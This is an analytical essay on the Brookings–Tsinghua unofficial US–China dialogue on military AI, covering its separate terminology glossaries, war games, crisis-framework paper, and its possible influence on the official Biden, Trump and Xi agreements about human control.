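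By the end of 2020 the teams had not announced a list of forbidden targets, a minimum level of human involvement or a rule on data. They also had no shared definitions, and a joint glossary came later. Allen wrote that the shared understandings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'. Fu's essay sounds more official, since she cited proposals by Xi Jinping and his foreign minister and wrote that "China is ready to work with the U.S." But she had no more power than Allen to commit her government.

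### Are limits easier to agree before deployment?

Allen mainly argued that the United States and China should agree on limits on AI-enabled weapons while they still could. Most of these systems were still immature, he wrote, and armies had not yet deployed them widely. Once armies had spent heavily on them and built them into their plans, they would be reluctant to give anything up. Meanwhile, each side's efforts to protect itself would alarm the other and push it to arm faster, which scholars call the security dilemma. He contrasted AI with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after countries had built and exploited the networks. Fu made the same point about nuclear weapons.

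Some history supports him. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had deployed them widely. But early limits don't always last. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When it came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft were beginning to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign. Late agreements can also work. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles they had already deployed. They knew what those missiles could do and could count them, neither of which was true of AI weapons in 2020.

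Acting too early is also risky. In Munich, Fu herself had said that premature rules can hold back a technology, though she meant AI in general. At the 2019 World Peace Forum, the Tsinghua computer scientist Sun Maosong had warned against setting norms too early. For weapons, the greater danger is probably that negotiators will ban something nobody wants and miss what armies later use.

Allen put norms, boundaries and confidence-building measures together, but his argument works best for outright prohibitions, because those require armies to give something up. Confidence-building measures can come later. In 1972, when both already had large fleets in service, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Soon after Allen wrote, CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, examined the benefits and drawbacks of possible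 confidence-building measures for military AI.

The first three rounds only modestly support his view. The experts could talk while the weapons were immature, but they agreed mainly on general principles. By January 2025, Forrest was citing Gaza and Ukraine as wars where the harm from AI was already visible.

### Primacy and restraint

Allen called for American leadership in AI before he wrote about it as something for rivals to restrain together. In *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, a 2017 article, he and the technology executive Amir Husain urged the United States to lead again, as it had in reaching the moon. In his education paper for the Brookings Institution in January 2019, he wrote that the United States must "at all costs preserve its position of primacy" in AI. Less than two years later, he wrote in Noema that "a runaway arms race is not inevitable".

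The two positions can be consistent. A country can try to have the best AI and still agree not to use it against dams or let it fire weapons without supervision. The United States competed with the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. Allen's word "runaway" does not rule out competition, and the 2019 paper covered weapons but was mostly about schools and the whole economy.

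The reasons Allen gave in 2019 are harder to reconcile with the later essay. He had warned that the country in second place could fall into "national strategic subservience". If that is true for the United States, it is also true for China, and Chinese leaders who believed it would have a strong reason to race and would be unlikely to accept American primacy as the basis for an agreement. Another CNAS publication, *Killer Apps* (2019), argued that talk of an AI arms race misjudges the risks and creates new ones. Allen came close to this argument in 2020, when he wrote that such talk would add strain to the relationship, but he did not withdraw his own earlier contribution to it.

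The difficulty lies in the phrase "at all costs", because a limit on weapons is worth negotiating only if it sometimes stops a country from doing something that would give it an advantage. In the Noema essay, Allen didn't say how much of its lead the United States should be willing to risk for such a limit.

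## What has the dialogue produced since 2020, and has it influenced governments?

By June 2026 the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds, including the three in 2019 and 2020. The hosts have described only some of the later ones in public:

| Date | Rounds held | What the hosts reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 7 | A working group on terminology, which began at the seventh round, meets for the first time |
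| February 18, 2024 | 9 | In Munich, the teams discuss their governments' definitions of six terms |
| January 2025 | 11 | Participants talk about the project at a public webinar |
| February 13–14, 2025 | 12 | In Munich, the teams propose 20 terms about the risks of AI |
| June 2026 | 14 | CISS publishes essays by five members of its team |

The teams met four times between the third round and August 2023, five times in the next 18 months, and only twice more by June 2026. Xiao Qian of CISS said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold, which may explain some of the gaps.

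### Who led the American side?

Until at least autumn 2021, Allen seems to have presided while Ryan Hass ran the work. Allen resigned from Brookings in June 2022.

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, told the Brookings webinar that he had led the American delegation "for the past couple of years". He did not name his predecessor. Kahl left the Pentagon in July 2023, so he can't have taken over much before the seventh or eighth round, and Hass most likely led the delegation before him. Allen may have attended some rounds between the third and the seventh, but the teams published their glossaries and their paper on military crises after he left.

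### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams first planned a single glossary. According to CISS (2023), the working group aimed to narrow differences in how the two sides understood AI terms. After the group's second meeting, in September 2023, CISS reported that 25 entries appeared on both sides' lists and that the experts intended to publish a joint glossary.

In April 2024, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* reported that the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, with "joint interpretation" of 25. That phrase probably overstates the agreement, since the number matches the 25 overlapping entries from September 2023, whose meaning the experts were still discussing, and the two teams later published separate definitions.

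Brookings released the American glossary on August 30, 2024 (Brookings, 2024). It added nine terms on March 15, 2025, and one more on January 20, 2026. The latest addition is apparently "dual-use technology", which is last on the list. The Chinese team published its own glossaries in parallel. The American definitions come mostly from government documents, but neither government has endorsed the project's texts.

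The Brookings Institution explained in 2024 that the teams did not want a "lowest common denominator". Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said at the webinar that differences between two sides' definitions can show how their technical traditions and ideas about security diverge. Neither team could change its own government's vocabulary, so a merged definition might have hidden a disagreement that would come back in official talks. Still, merging is possible with enough time. Xiao pointed out that the five recognized nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of discussion.

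The Chinese definition of an autonomous weapon comes from CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which relies on a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022.

| Question | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| What is an autonomous weapon? | One that can select and attack targets, once activated, without further action by an operator | No single test; autonomy may exist at some stages of an attack and not at others |
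| What if an operator can override it? | It is still autonomous | It may be "acceptable" if it stays under human control and obeys the law of war |
| Which weapons are "unacceptable"? | No such category | Lethal weapons that run without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill regardless of target, and learn beyond human prediction |

Suppose an army launches a drone that circles over a battlefield, finds a radar and dives into it, while an operator watches and can call it off. Under the American definition, this is an autonomous weapon, but it isn't an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because a person can stop it. If China proposes a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American official who hasn't read the Chinese definition may think the ban covers the drone. Read literally, the ban would cover only weapons with all the listed traits. China would give up very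 little, because few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

The Chinese definition of "meaningful human control" is stricter in one respect. CISS says the phrase is "not an official military term" but takes it to mean that a person confirms the decision at critical points, including just before a strike. The American definition requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. It doesn't require anyone to confirm the strike at the last moment, so under this definition an operator could launch the circling drone and let it choose which radar to strike.

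The nine later American terms deal mainly with risk and escalation. Brookings defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or would immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. Many people understand the phrase to mean human extinction, but this threshold is far lower. Twenty percent is about 1.6 billion people, and they would not have to die for the event to qualify. A long worldwide power failure could also meet the definition. "Catastrophic risk" is defined with the same percentages for a single nation. The thresholds at least make the American experts' meaning clear to a Chinese reader, but someone who wants to discuss human extinction will need another term.

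### War games

The participants also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, told the Brookings webinar that they began with simple written scenarios. One of the first combined AI with the use of nuclear weapons. Later, when they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to contain a crisis that an AI error had started. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and each side's choice of subject showed what it feared most.

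Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said that almost everyone in the games kept insisting on human control. This is encouraging, but the players were experts with time to think and no losses to avenge. A commander under attack might behave differently. In its April 2024 report, CISS promised a publication on the scenarios, but it did not include one when it listed the project's output in June 2026.

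The participants disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human thinking across most tasks. Hass had found the Chinese team more skeptical about when it would arrive. Lu doubted that the methods then in use would lead to AGI, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely about this. Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believe, because a leader who thinks a machine is that capable may let it make decisions about war. Her point has become more relevant because AI has improved very quickly, and the temptation to delegate such decisions has grown.

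### The paper on AI-powered crises

Members of both teams later wrote a paper together, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which Melanie Sisson proposed a framework and three colleagues responded. Xiao cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan in it, so it must date from after that, and probably from before May 2026, because it doesn't mention that month's agreement to hold official talks.

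Sisson divides a crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** An AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative way, deliberately or by accident.
2. **Action.** The military platform does something. A patrol drone, say, mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires.
3. **Effect.** People die, or the attack destroys equipment, infrastructure or part of the natural environment.
4. **Response.** The injured country limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it uses AI-enabled weapons too, these can fail in turn and start the cycle again.

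The two governments can't deal with every possible cause at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. The first is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability. If a false nuclear warning would do 1,000 times as much harm as a drone's mistake, but the drone's mistake is anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times as likely, the governments can't use the formula to decide which problem should come first.

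The second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis. It avoids probabilities but gives more weight to the dangers analysts have thought about most. The third is based on how soon a technology will be ready for military use. Sisson acknowledges that all three are imperfect and that there is no reason to trust one over the others. The framework is therefore more useful for setting a meeting's agenda than for guiding its decisions.

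Kahl raises a more fundamental objection in the same paper, that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". Arms control is hardest when inspectors can't tell military technology from civilian technology, and software that could attack a network may be on civilian computers as well as military ones. Observers can also hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI. To prove it was complying with an agreement, an army would have to reveal so much that it might expose its weaknesses to spies.

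He therefore prefers measures that would help even without a verifiable treaty. The two countries could give notice of exercises with drone swarms, exchange their methods for testing military AI without sharing code, and agree on what to say when a system does something its operators did not intend. They could also agree on ways to check that a message on an official channel is genuine and not faked with AI. His own objection mostly doesn't apply to these ideas, because each side could see whether the other was cooperating. It does apply to his proposal that a human authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air, because the other side would have no way to know whether a person had really decided.

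Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, wanted a more detailed framework. He suggested that armies log AI failures and separate the errors they can explain from those they cannot. He would combine the ranking methods by starting with technologies close to deployment and watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly. He also thought the human role should depend on the task, with a person approving or supervising decisions in nuclear command and lethal targeting, while some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run alone. Sun warned that in many systems the human's role is already "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

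Sun added to the verification problem Kahl raised. Many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so separating the two is often technically impossible. Sun would rather improve communication in a crisis. That is sensible, but the error logs he proposes would help the other country only if an army shared them, and few armies disclose their failures.

Xiao thought the political problem had to come first. She argued that each country arms out of fear of the other, and that rebuilding basic trust was the only way forward. She asked both governments to define the areas where they could not cooperate and stop enlarging them. She blamed much of the distrust on American export controls and investment limits, and was less specific about what China had done to cause it. In a closing comment, Sisson replied that her model was a deliberate simplification, meant to help people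 prepare for a time when politics allows more cooperation.

### Did the experts influence Biden and Xi?

The strongest claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings Institution webinar that the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that "we're proud to say" Biden and Xi had since endorsed the principle. He stopped short of saying that the dialogue caused this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, came closer and traced the progress back to the glossary. The order of events is as follows:

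- **March 2021:** A US commission on AI and national security, which Congress had created, advises the government to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.
- **October 2022:** The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.
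- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI.
- **Spring 2024:** In a statement issued weeks before those talks, the Brookings Institution lists human control of the final nuclear decision among the two teams' shared understandings.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima, Peru.

The experts stated the idea before the presidents did, but it was already US policy, so the dialogue could not have persuaded Biden to adopt it. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when his office led work on the 2022 review. The idea may well have come to the dialogue from the US government.

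The experts could have made a difference in China, which had made no comparable public promise. In May 2024 an American official was still publicly urging China and Russia to make one. The Chinese team was well connected. It included retired officers and, according to CISS, "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two scholars from the military's National University of Defense Technology also worked on the glossary. Such people could have explained to officials what the Americans meant and why the promise was safe to give.

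There is no public evidence that the experts brought about the two presidents' agreement. American officials could make the same request directly, and China gave up little by agreeing, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) credits the consensus to the two presidents and does not claim it for the dialogue. The experts probably made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but the agreement could easily have happened without them.

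The principle is also narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American policy of 2022 also covers actions that inform that decision. A leader could keep the final choice and still act on a false warning from an AI system. Qi Haotian of Peking University, who wrote on military AI for the June 2026 report, similarly argued that AI is spreading through many parts of these systems and that protecting human control over the launch decision is not enough. He also worried about AI that helps the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then feel it must use those forces before it loses them, even with humans in charge on both sides. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to look for narrower limits.

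### Can unofficial talks work?

In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded at a United Nations conference, Hass said he had met skepticism about Track II dialogues both inside and outside government. Governments can ignore whatever the participants agree on, and the participants may know little about what their own militaries are doing. When a journalist asked the January 2025 panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI were alike, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable ones from China.

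R. David Edelman, a member of the American team who once worked on technology policy in the White House, replied to Hass that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. He said outsiders can work through an idea at length, and governments can then adopt it or deny any connection with it. He compared this to the UN expert groups on cybersecurity he had taken part in. He argued that Track II should supply better ideas than official talks, but didn't claim that it has more access.

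Edelman is right about officials' time, and the talks cost very little compared with even a small military accident. But his comparison with those UN groups is generous, because governments choose the groups' members and receive their reports. His answer also makes success hard to measure, because he can partly credit the dialogue when a government adopts an idea and say the talks were meant to be deniable when none does.

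Xiao, from the Chinese side, told the Brookings Institution webinar that the project had achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". He said confidence-building measures had become less certain as trust declined. In 2026 Hass called progress "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest looks like a better foundation than the trust Xiao asked for in the joint paper, since the talks have survived several years in which the two governments barely trusted each other.

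### The official talks

The first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called it "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast, saying that the two governments had not prepared properly and arrived with different expectations of the agenda and results. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks and misuse of AI, while the Chinese also objected to American restrictions on their technology.

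This casts some doubt on the dialogue's claim to have prepared the way. Weeks earlier, the Brookings Institution had written that one reason the teams worked discreetly was to give the two governments confidence in dealing with each other directly. After nine rounds, well-connected experts on both sides had not helped the officials arrive with the same agenda, though the governments may not have asked them to.

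No second meeting followed under Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. She called the main obstacles "less technical than political" and criticized Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda. She suggested starting with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, naming emergency contacts in each government, and avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting.

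The experts disagreed about whether military AI belonged on the agenda. In 2024 Brookings had wanted officials to discuss it. Sun, writing in Xiao and colleagues, advised officials to build on existing principles and not to rush into substantive military talks, because secrecy and distrust would make such talks hard. His advice is realistic, but it would leave military AI, the dialogue's original subject, mostly to the unofficial channel.

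The official talks resumed in September. The two sides held their first exchange on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The two governments' announcements used different terms, the kind of difference the parallel glossaries record. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue" in otherwise almost identical words. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text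 did not use the term. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so a Chinese official could reasonably be unsure whether an "SI incident" includes a failure in an ordinary drone.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, it is hard to know whether the channel would work in a crisis.

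Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The meeting went ahead even though the United States had just tightened its limits on AI chip exports, which Xiao had advised against.

The next day Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This covers much more than nuclear weapons and is close to what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams affirmed in 2020. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves every target a computer suggests, without time to check any of them, would still meet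 it.
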